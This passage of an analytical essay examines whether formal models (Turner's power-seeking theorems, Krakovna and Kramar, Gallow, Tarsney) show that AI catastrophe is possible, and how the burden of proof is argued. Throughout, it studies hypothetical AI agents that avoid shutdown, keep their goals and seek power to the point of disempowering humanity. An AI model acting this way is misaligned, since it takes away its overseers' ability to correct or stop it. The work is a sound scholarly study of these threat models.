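# Possibility models and the burden of proof in arguments about AI risk

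## What does it mean to say a model shows that AI catastrophe is possible?

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rest on idealised deductive models, in which a conclusion is proved from simplified assumptions, whether or not any real system satisfies them. The conclusion here is that agents with many different goals would avoid shutdown and seek power. The feared catastrophe is that real AI systems would do the same and permanently take control of the future from humans. Critics object that real AI systems may look nothing like the agents in the models. One reply is that the models are meant to show that catastrophe is possible, or that nobody has ruled it out, not to predict it. This reply often leads to the further claim that if catastrophe is possible, people who call AI safe have to prove that it is.

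### Agents, goals and power

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. It pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. In *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, the Future of Life Institute gives the example of a distance runner whose final goal is to complete a marathon and whose instrumental goals are to buy new trainers and build up stamina.

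Many of the models add a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Suppose the runner assigns each outcome a numerical utility, with 10 for a fast finish, 6 for a slow one and 0 for dropping out injured. A hard training plan gives a 50% chance of a fast finish, 20% of a slow one and 30% of injury. For a gentle plan, the chances are 10%, 80% and 10%. Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives an expected utility of 6.2 for the hard plan and 5.8 for the gentle one, so an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the hard plan. A runner who dreads injury would assign different utilities, and the rule does not determine which utilities are right.

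The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this picture to machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. In the abstract he posted in 2007, Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the reasoning about shutdown by saying that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off.

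Omohundro (2009), in the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that an advanced machine would come to maximise expected utility. He appeals to a theorem from economics on which any agent that doesn't do so can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without getting anywhere better. Omohundro argues that a machine able to rewrite itself would find such flaws and remove them.

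The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure of that last step. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pointed out that an agent that never expects to meet a clever exploiter loses little by having some incoherent beliefs. But Bostrom kept the underlying idea and developed it into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These values include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The companion orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine might care only about the digits of pi.

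Bostrom's thesis moves, with a "therefore", from the claim that certain things would help with most goals to the claim that most agents will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. For a catastrophe, agents would also have to pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

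Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument shows where power-seeking does its work. Power-seeking here means acting so as to gain or keep the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would get them.
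2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, with high impact (over $1 trillion of damage, say).
5. Some of this power-seeking will scale up until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
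6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 all involve power-seeking. Thorstad adds that the leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith avoided relying on models of utility maximisation and assigned a probability to each premise. The overall estimate is the product of these probabilities, so six premises at 80% each would give about 26%. Carlsmith's own overall estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022.

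### Ladders, droplets and even primes

The vocabulary for claims that something is merely possible comes from the philosophy of history. William Dray (1957), in the chapter *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, borrowed a magazine story about a baseball broadcast. A long fly ball is going to hit high up on the fence, and the announcer reports that the centre fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high cannot work out how. The fielder had run up the ladder to a scorekeeper's platform at the back of centre field. This answers their question, without revealing the fielder's motives or whether such catches happen often.

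Dray called this explaining how-possibly. It rebuts a presumption that something could not have happened, whereas explaining why-necessarily shows that it had to happen. The now common contrast between how-possibly and how-actually came later. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, traces one influential version to Robert Brandon, who in 1990 used the terms for accounts of how a trait evolved. For Brandon, a how-actually explanation has all the evidence it needs and a how-possibly explanation has only part of it. He therefore treated a how-possibly explanation as incomplete, while Dray treated it as a complete answer to a different question. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, instead distinguishes the two by whether they concern possibility or actuality. On that account, a how-possibly explanation describes how something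 could come about, a how-actually explanation describes how it did or does, and a model only provides evidence for one or the other.

The AI case lacks two features of the baseball story. First, the listeners trusted the announcer, so they already had good reason to think that the fielder had caught the ball. They only needed an explanation of how the catch was possible given the height of the fence. Nobody has reported an AI catastrophe that needs a similar explanation. Second, the ladder was really there. If someone had made it up, the listeners would have learned that a fielder with a ladder can reach twenty feet, but nothing about the game.

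An example from physics shows how an explanation can be worth having even when the mechanism it proposes may well not exist. An oil droplet bouncing on a vibrating fluid can "walk" across the surface, pushed along by its own waves. Some of its behaviour looks like a quantum particle's, and the system resembles an old theory of Louis de Broglie's in which a wave guides each particle. Evans and Thébault (2020), in *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?*, conclude that the experiments are valuable as how-possibly explanation and not as confirmation. Watching the droplets can help someone understand how a wave could steer a particle, but it doesn't provide evidence that waves steer electrons.

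Defenders of the AI models sometimes make a stronger comparison, to existence proofs. In mathematics, an existence proof shows that at least one thing of some kind exists. It doesn't show how common such things are. For example, the number 2 proves that there are even primes, although it is the only one. Outside mathematics, an observed case can show that something is possible, as the first powered flight did for powered flight. A theorem about a model proves that there is a mathematical structure in which the agent avoids shutdown, but it doesn't prove that anything in the world has that structure.

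### Possible, not ruled out, likely

People who say that AI catastrophe "could happen" may mean that it is possible, that it is not ruled out, or that it is likely enough to worry about.

The strength of a claim that an outcome is possible depends on the kind of possibility meant. Dray listed several kinds, including physical, logical, rational and moral possibility. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility, and he warns in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine whatever goal one likes would be easy in practice. An outcome can be free of contradiction even if no machine that people could build or would train could bring it about.

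An outcome is not ruled out if it is compatible with what we know. Someone who has not done the arithmetic cannot rule out that 1,001 is prime, even though it equals 7 × 11 × 13 and so could not be prime. Similarly, "We cannot rule out that AI will disempower humanity" may be true only because we know too little, and a person can accept it without granting that anyone has shown such an outcome to be possible.

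Neither of the weaker claims establishes how likely a catastrophe is. A lottery ticket can win whether the lottery has a hundred tickets or a hundred million.

The best-known authors differ in how much they claim. Omohundro predicted that the robot *will* resist unless its designers take precautions. Bostrom concluded more cautiously that we "cannot blithely assume" that a machine devoted to the digits of pi would leave human interests alone. Carlsmith said that building such agents seems to risk human disempowerment "at least in principle", and then spent most of a long report on whether to expect it in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini advise readers to take these arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof or very high probability. A defender who claims only bare possibility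 is therefore claiming less than Omohundro or Carlsmith did, and this weaker claim is easier to defend but supports fewer conclusions.

### The defence, step by step

Laid out in full, the defence of the models runs as follows:

1. Within the model, power-seeking follows from the assumptions.
2. The assumptions are coherent, or describe a world that could credibly be ours.
3. So catastrophic power-seeking by AI is possible, or at least not ruled out.
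4. So those who claim that AI systems are safe must show it.

This is a reconstruction from several authors, and none of those named here asserts the whole of it. Step 1 comes from those who prove formal results, among them Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their power-seeking theorems, which Thorstad examines at length, show that in a class of models, most goals favour actions that keep more options open. Tarsney offers a more recent formal case that power is a convergent instrumental goal in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but expressly declines to defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky. Tarsney argues that the results are more likely to predict what future agents do the more we expect those agents to have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

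The clearest statements of steps 2 and 3 come from work unrelated to AI. A conference abstract from the International Network for Economic Method, a society for the philosophy of economics, collects several of them. Robert Sugden describes economic models as credible worlds, and Till Grüne-Yanoff holds that models can rebut claims of impossibility by establishing that something is possible. In biology, Pearson reports, Patrick Forber argues that a purely formal model need only show that an outcome is consistent with a specific set of information. These claims are about what modelling can achieve in general, so applying them to shutdown and power-seeking requires a further argument.

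The first disputed move, from model to possibility, is the inference from steps 1 and 2 to step 3. Coherent assumptions guarantee only a logical possibility, whereas credible ones might support a claim about machines that people could actually build, provided someone can say what makes them credible. Step 3 also changes the outcome from avoiding an off switch to disempowering people, and an agent in a model can do the first without doing the second.

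Step 4, the second disputed move, goes from possibility to burden of proof, a term with two senses here. The evidential burden is the duty to give reasons before expecting others to believe a claim. The decision burden is a rule about who must produce evidence and what happens while a question remains unsettled. A drug regulator, for example, may impose a decision burden by keeping a new drug off the market until its maker supplies trial results, even if nobody at the agency believes the drug is harmful. Engineers usually meet such a demand with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

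People state step 4 openly mostly in informal debate. In his essay *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, Jason Crawford reviewed the theorems and experiments available at the time and found no strong theoretical or empirical basis for the belief, though he granted that this does not prove we will never see such behaviour. One reader answered that the burden of proof was "strongly on those who think this isn't a risk", and added that a mathematical formalism would do little to boost their confidence, since anyone can see that money and collaborators help people get what they want. So the reader placed the burden on the sceptics because power-seeking already looked likely, which is a better reason than bare possibility and doesn't depend on the models. By contrast, after a 2023 public debate in which Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat, a commenter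 on the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* accused Tegmark of reversing the burden of proof. Crawford's reader was plainly talking about belief, and said they would need a proof to the contrary to give this one up. A regulator with no settled belief either way would still need a rule for what developers may do in the meantime.

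## What do the formal models of power-seeking prove?

Defenders of the models start from the claim that power-seeking follows from the models' assumptions. This is true, but only in technical senses of "power" and "most goals" that are narrower than the ordinary ones. The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), presented in 2021 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Some researchers had dismissed the worry about power-seeking machines as reading human instincts into software. Turner and colleagues set out to show that the tendency comes from the structure of many environments, regardless of the agent's instincts.

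### States, visits and power

The setting is the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts in steps. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number each time it is there. A policy picks an action for every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t. An optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward.

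Turner and colleagues first ignore rewards and look at where the agent can go. They describe a policy by its discounted visits, meaning how often it takes the agent to each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent has entered a state it can never leave. Its discounted visits to that state total 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and its visits to every other state total zero. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times reward. The agent's options at a state are the patterns of visits that policies can produce from there, so it has only one option at a state with no exit.

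The power of a state is then, roughly, the value an agent could attain from it by acting optimally, averaged over a range of reward functions. In full:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (best attainable value from s − reward at s)

The subtraction removes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Under this definition, which doesn't refer to other agents, a person in handcuffs has little power because the handcuffs get in the way of most goals. One action seeks power relative to another if it leads to states with more power on average.

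### A fork with three endings

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it stops, it shuts down and stays shut down for ever. If it continues, it reaches a junction, where it chooses between two end states, A and B, and stays in the one it chose. Let the agent be perfectly patient, so that only the reward of its final state matters. There are six ways to hand out the rewards 3, 2 and 1:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best first action |
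|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | stop |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | stop |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | continue |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | continue |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | continue |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | continue |

Continuing is optimal in four of the six arrangements, and stopping is optimal in the other two. This holds for any numbers that differ, because the highest is assigned to shutdown in only a third of the arrangements.

If the three rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown position is the average of a single draw, 1/2, because the agent has nothing left to choose. At the junction the agent can take the better of two draws, so the power there is their expected maximum, 2/3. With n end states to choose from, the power would be n/(n + 1), or 10/11 for ten end states.

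This result depends on the agent's ability to choose between A and B, not on the number of possible outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides between A and B instead. Stopping is then better in two of the six cases, continuing is better in two, and two are ties. The ties occur when shutdown has a reward of 2, because continuing is then worth the average of 1 and 3, which is also 2.

The agent's choice also depends on how heavily it discounts later rewards. If the junction gives no reward and γ is 0.5, a reward at A or B counts half as much as the same reward for shutdown, because it arrives one step later. A reward of 3 at A or B is then worth 1.5, which is less than a reward of 2 for shutting down immediately. The agent therefore shuts down in four of the six cases.

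### What "most" means

To get from the fork to a theorem, Turner and colleagues need a way of comparing options that lead to different places. They do it by relabelling. One state offers at least as many options as another if, after swapping the names of some states in pairs, everything the agent could do from the second is something it could do from the first. (They can ignore options that no reward function would ever make uniquely best.) They then prove two theorems that hold at every discount rate:

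1. States with more options have more power, for most reward functions.
2. Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can enter only through those actions, and one region offers at least as many options as the other. Then for most reward functions, entering the region with more options is the better choice.

"Most" has an exact meaning here. A reward function's permutations are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to the states, and Turner and colleagues call the set of them an orbit. The table above shows the orbit of 3, 2, 1 over the three end states. One action is better than another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is strictly better under at least as many reward functions as the other is.

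So "most" can mean an exact tie. A reward function that gives the same reward in every state is the only member of its orbit, and it favors neither action. If one action offers strictly more options, in a sense that Turner and colleagues define, they can also show that in at least one orbit more reward functions favor that action than favor the other. The same comparison works for probability distributions over reward functions, which suits an observer who is unsure what the agent wants.

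The proof pairs each row of the table in which stopping is best with a row in which continuing is best. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns the first row into the second. Two different rows remain different after the swap, so no two rows in which stopping is best are paired with the same row. Continuing is therefore best in at least as many rows as stopping.

The theorems count every permutation of the rewards equally, however unlikely it is that anyone would build an agent with those rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and later remark that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorems therefore don't give the probability that a particular system will seek power. Estimating that probability requires a further claim about how likely each permutation is, and Thorstad bases an objection on the lack of such a claim. Even *The Veto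 Variable* (2026), which describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible, treats the theorems as results about tendencies across goals, not about any fixed agent.

### From options to shutdown

Exact copies are rare, and Turner and colleagues concede that the symmetries their two theorems require are hard to satisfy. Even the fork lacks an exact copy at ordinary discount rates, because reaching A takes one step more than reaching shutdown. This is why the impatient agent could choose shutdown. For shutdown, they rely on a further result that needs much less symmetry but covers only agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time.

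Such an agent ignores whatever it earns along the way. For any particular resting place, most reward functions will not lead the agent to settle there if it could settle elsewhere. A robot of this kind might pause in the middle of a room and then move on, but it can't move on from being shut down, so for most reward functions it has to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In one position, going left kills the player, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Going left is a mistake for most reward functions, although most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's own score.

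Turner and colleagues use a small counterexample to show that optimality does not by definition imply seeking power. From one state, the agent can still reach three end states, which gives a power of 3/4 with uniformly distributed rewards. From another, it can reach only two of those three, which gives a power of 2/3. Passing through the more powerful state is a detour for an agent heading to either of those two end states. The best of the three rewards lies at one of the two with probability 2/3, so moving to the less powerful state is optimal with that same probability.

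The paper's results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, but learned policies are rarely optimal, and in many real tasks the agent can't observe everything. Turner and colleagues write that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they don't yet understand when a policy that seeks power in their sense takes it away from others. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else in the environment, which is much closer to the feared catastrophe than anything the theorems establish.

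### Agents that fall short of optimal

Assuming perfect optimality can lead to strange conclusions about power. Turner and colleagues point out in an appendix that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces the optimal agent with almost any procedure that takes in a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome.

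They require the procedure to be retargetable. A procedure is retargetable from shutdown to survival if one fixed rearrangement turns every setting that leads to shutdown into one that leads to survival. In every orbit of settings, at least as many then lead to survival as to shutdown. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, the settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to shutdown by at least n to 1. At the fork, two rearrangements do this, one swapping the reward for shutdown with that of A and the other swapping it with that of B. This gives the majority of four to two in the table.

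Many procedures pass the test. One reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1. Another is a simple learning algorithm that tries out actions and then repeats the one that seemed to give the highest reward. A third ignores its setting and picks one of the possible endings at random. It survives more often than not only because it survives in most of the endings, so the word "seek" can imply very little here. A procedure that always chooses death fails the test, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

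Turner and Tadepalli also analyze Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning agent, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not retarget it. A better explorer that stays in the first room to get a key would leave to get a sword if the two items swapped values. They speculate from such cases that more capable training methods are more retargetable, and so will produce stronger tendencies. They also name three situations in which their results are not concerning or do not apply: the AI shares human interests, its decisions are not retargetable, or people can retarget only its immediate actions and not the final outcomes.

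Turner collected this work in a doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and summarised the quantitative result there as follows: a greater proportion of settings lead to power-seeking as more power is at stake. The dissertation also includes Turner's estimate of a roughly 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, but none of its theorems yields that number. Turner later came to doubt how much the theorems show about trained systems.

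### Goals that fit the training

Developers train a system until it behaves well, which rules out many of the goals that a random draw could produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether systems with the remaining goals still tend to avoid shutdown.

They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit what the agent did. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

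Suppose the trained agent faces a situation that never came up in training and must choose between shutting down and carrying on. None of the states ahead of it occurred in training, so swapping their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose the learned goal gives a reward of 5 for shutdown and 2 for each visit to another state, which the agent could keep returning to, and that these visits add up to two after discounting. Shutting down earns 5 and carrying on earns 4, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down earns 2 and carrying on earns 10, so the agent carries on.

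Each state of this kind allows another swap. If there are n such states, the compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1. With nine states, at least 90% of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, not counting those indifferent between the two. More states qualify as the agent becomes more patient.

The model's treatment of shutdown contributes a good deal to this, because its agent receives the shutdown reward only once, whereas the agents of Turner and colleagues keep receiving it forever. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Without that assumption, swapping the rewards can fail to make the agent avoid shutdown. For example, if the reward is −1 for shutdown and −2 for a state with three discounted visits, shutting down gives a total of −1 and carrying on gives −6. After the swap, the totals are −2 and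 −3, so the agent still prefers to shut down.

Krakovna and Kramar list their other assumptions, which they hope later work will relax: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, there are finitely many states and actions, the discount rate is high, and the new situation leads to no state the agent met in training. The random pick matters most for prediction. If training tends to produce simple goals, for example, or the goals developers intended, then the goal it produces might not lead the agent to avoid shutdown, even if most compatible goals would.

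### A model built on resources

An older model starts from resources instead of options. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, divides a universe into regions. An agent decides how to spread its resources among the regions, and this determines what resources it has at the next step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015). In MIRI's summary, agents in the model trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than taking resources by force, and powerful agents have an incentive to reshape the places where humans live unless they value the state of those places for its own sake. MIRI wanted to show that Omohundro's intuitions can be stated formally, and did not intend the model to be surprising. The result depends on particular rules for how regions change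 and produce resources.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires might as well be random, and works out what follows. The agent, called Sia, maximises expected utility, where the utility of a possible world is a score for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow draws these scores at random. Every world has the same expected score, a score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and the scores are independent of one another.

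What these models prove depends a good deal on what counts as a world. In what Gallow calls a "grand world" decision, the description of a world includes what Sia did to bring it about. In a "small world" decision it doesn't, so different acts can lead to the same outcome. Gallow thinks grand worlds suit the real case better. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi might prefer not to stop to seize the world's resources, and a small-world model can't represent that preference. Gallow notes that Turner and colleagues and Benson-Tilsen and Soares all begin with small worlds.

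In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either act, whatever the acts are. This holds even if Sia must choose between shutting down and staying on, provided no further choices follow.

When there are three or more acts to choose from, Sia is more likely to pick those that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known world and another to a coin toss between two worlds. The coin toss is worth the average of two random scores, which tends to be closer to the middle than a single score and so is less likely to be the highest of several. If scores follow a normal distribution, as Gallow assumes for this result, the average of two varies only about 71% as much as a single score. The resulting bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. Gallow also proves that in a grand world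 with n acts, each has a chance of at least 1/2^(n−1), so with three acts, none falls below 25%.

When Sia makes a series of decisions, it is biased towards acts that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take one prize today or wait for tomorrow's prizes, and taking any prize ends the game. It would take today's prize only if it wanted that one more than all the later ones, so it will probably wait. Gallow finds the same bias in an agent that commits to a whole plan at the start, because most of the available plans begin with waiting.

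Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two random scores, while changing them gives it a single score. If all the scores come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3, by the same arithmetic as at the fork. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the broader claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, arguing that abandoning a goal is not a failure to pursue a goal the agent still has. Gallow assumes that Sia judges the change by its present desires.

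Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. A game of Russian roulette shows why wanting choices is different from wanting to live. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Many more plans involve playing at least one round than taking the safe option at once. If Sia's desires are random and it commits itself to a plan, it will therefore very probably play.

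This doesn't contradict what Turner and colleagues proved. At the fork, Gallow's reasoning also favours continuing, because only continuing brings a further choice. But Gallow denies that survival and a wider choice always go together, or that getting rid of humans would leave an agent with more to choose from, since other people tend to force decisions on us. He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

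### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney is somewhat more sympathetic to the idea that artificial agents pursue power by default. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he replaces the Markov decision process with a finite tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes, so he doesn't have to assume that an agent adds up rewards over time.

The agent who moves through the tree is a random agent, by which Tarsney means an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities are drawn at random. The draw must meet three conditions. Reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes doesn't change their probability, no possible set of utilities is excluded, and the chance of drawing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes is zero. Tarsney places no other conditions on the distribution, so unlike Gallow he doesn't require the utilities to be independent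 of one another.

Power is the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney compares positions in four ways and asks how a random agent would choose if it could move to only one of two positions:

1. One position offers every lottery that the other does, and some more. The agent is more likely than not to choose it. It is not certain to, because its favourite lottery may be available in both.
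2. One position widens the other's range in every direction, so that there is always a way to do a little better, whatever the agent wants. The agent chooses it with probability 1.
3. One position offers everything that the other does and more, but only after relabelling the outcomes. The agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other, and may be no more likely.
4. One position has room to spare in every direction around a relabelled copy of the other's range. The agent is more likely than not to choose it, but not certain to.

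A small example shows why relabelling weakens the third result. One position gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels X and Y in the second position, it offers everything the first does and one more option. But under the original labels, an agent that prefers X to Y will choose the first position, and one that prefers Y to X will choose the second. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

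The first two results give some support to the claim about survival. If an agent that stays on can always produce the same lottery as shutdown by doing nothing, then staying on offers everything that shutdown offers and usually more. Tarsney calls this assumption a modest idealisation. It treats being switched off and sitting idle as the same outcome, but in Gallow's grand worlds they are different outcomes, and an agent may prefer one to the other. Much of the apparent disagreement between Tarsney and Gallow about survival comes from this difference in how they describe outcomes.

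The results also show that if one position widens another's range of possibilities in every direction, any agent that is not indifferent to everything will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain that power. Tarsney grants, though, that real options rarely meet this condition, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening up others.

Tarsney's fifth result shows that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has to choose between two powers. The power to veto lets it eliminate one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely at 1/9 each. The power to promote lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

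An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and all the others 1. It gets an expected utility of 1 from vetoing the bad outcome and 11/12 from promoting a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets only 1/9 from a veto but 1/4 from promoting its favourite. A random draw could meet Tarsney's three conditions and still produce almost only agents of the first type, or almost only agents of the second. Without knowing more about the draw, nobody can say which power a random agent would prefer. The power measure of Turner and colleagues gives every state a number, but that number depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions.

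An agent's behaviour becomes easier to predict as it gets close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected-utility maximiser, because it can have its favourite outcome. It also no longer has to trade off vetoing outcomes against promoting them, since it can do both. Expected utility changes only a little when the available lotteries change a little, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most such agents would be tempted by it unless they already had very good prospects or would lose a lot by trying. In a world where many powerful parties keep one another in check, as happens among humans today, nobody gets such a chance, and instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do.

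Tarsney also leaves open when a search for power turns into an attempt to take power from others. If friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, each has absolute power in Tarsney's sense, and nobody has lost any. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random, either.

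### What each result assumes and concludes

- Turner and colleagues assume an optimal agent in a finite, fully observable environment with suitable symmetries. They conclude that keeping more options open is better for at least as many permutations of any reward function as keeping fewer, and that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown.
- Turner and Tadepalli assume a decision procedure, optimal or not, that some rearrangement of its settings would redirect. They conclude that if n distinct rearrangements redirect it towards a set of outcomes, the settings that favour those outcomes outnumber the rest by at least n to 1, leaving ties aside.
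- Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from those that fit the agent's behaviour, that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that it faces a wholly new situation. They conclude that it will probably avoid shutdown there.
- Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that allocates resources across regions under fixed rules. They conclude that a powerful agent has an incentive to reshape regions where humans live, unless it values the state of those regions for its own sake.
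- Gallow assumes random, independent desires and outcomes that record how they came about. He concludes that rationality favours leaving less to chance, having more choices later and, in many decisions, keeping one's desires, but that it does not generally favour survival or gathering resources.
- Tarsney assumes an expected-utility maximiser with random utilities over final outcomes. He concludes that such agents tend to prefer more power where the options have a clear ranking, that many options have none, and that the prediction is strongest for agents with a real chance at near-absolute power.

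## When does a model show that something is possible in the world?

Philosophers of science have studied when a theorem about a model shows that something is possible in the world, mostly using examples from economics, biology and climate research.

### Logical, physical and epistemic possibility

A model can describe a wheel that returns 1.1 units of energy for every unit it receives. If its owner keeps feeding the output back in, one unit grows to about 2.6 after ten turns. The model contains no contradiction, so the wheel is logically possible, but it is physically impossible because energy cannot come from nothing.

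A perpetual motion wheel was as physically impossible in the Middle Ages as it is now. But it was epistemically possible for a medieval builder who had never heard of the conservation of energy, because he could not have ruled it out.

A consistent model therefore shows only that something is logically possible. To show that the wheel is possible in the world, we would also need a reason to think that a real wheel could satisfy the opening assumption. More careful mathematics would not help, since the arithmetic is already correct.

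*Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025) contrasts epistemic possibility with objective possibility, which concerns how the world could be, regardless of what anyone knows. Something can be possible in either sense without being possible in the other. The wheel was epistemically possible for the builder, although nobody could have made it. A coin that has just landed heads could have landed tails, but anyone who saw it land knows that it didn't.

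Physical possibility is one kind of objective possibility, and researchers often need a narrower kind. For example, a species cannot evolve from one viable form to another through a form that cannot survive. A healthy organism may therefore be impossible to evolve, even if a laboratory could make it by assembling genes directly. Whether such an organism is possible depends on the process that would have to produce it.

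Scientists justify claims about possibility in two main ways, according to *Modal inferences in science* (Hirvonen, Koskinen and Pättiniemi, 2021). They can observe the thing or bring it about, as chemists did when they built genetic systems with six and eight letters instead of the usual four. Or they can show that it is possible relative to some body of theory. A proof from idealised assumptions can only show possibility in the second way, so its conclusion about the world is no more secure than the theory behind it.

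Patrick Forber's work on how-possibly explanation in biology makes explicit that whether an outcome is possible depends on the information it has to be consistent with. That information may contain only general constraints, such as the rules of inheritance, or also local facts about a particular lineage. A population model may show that natural selection could produce some trait in an idealised population. To show that selection could have produced it in a given species of beetle, biologists also need evidence about the beetles' ancestors and surroundings.

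### Schelling's coins

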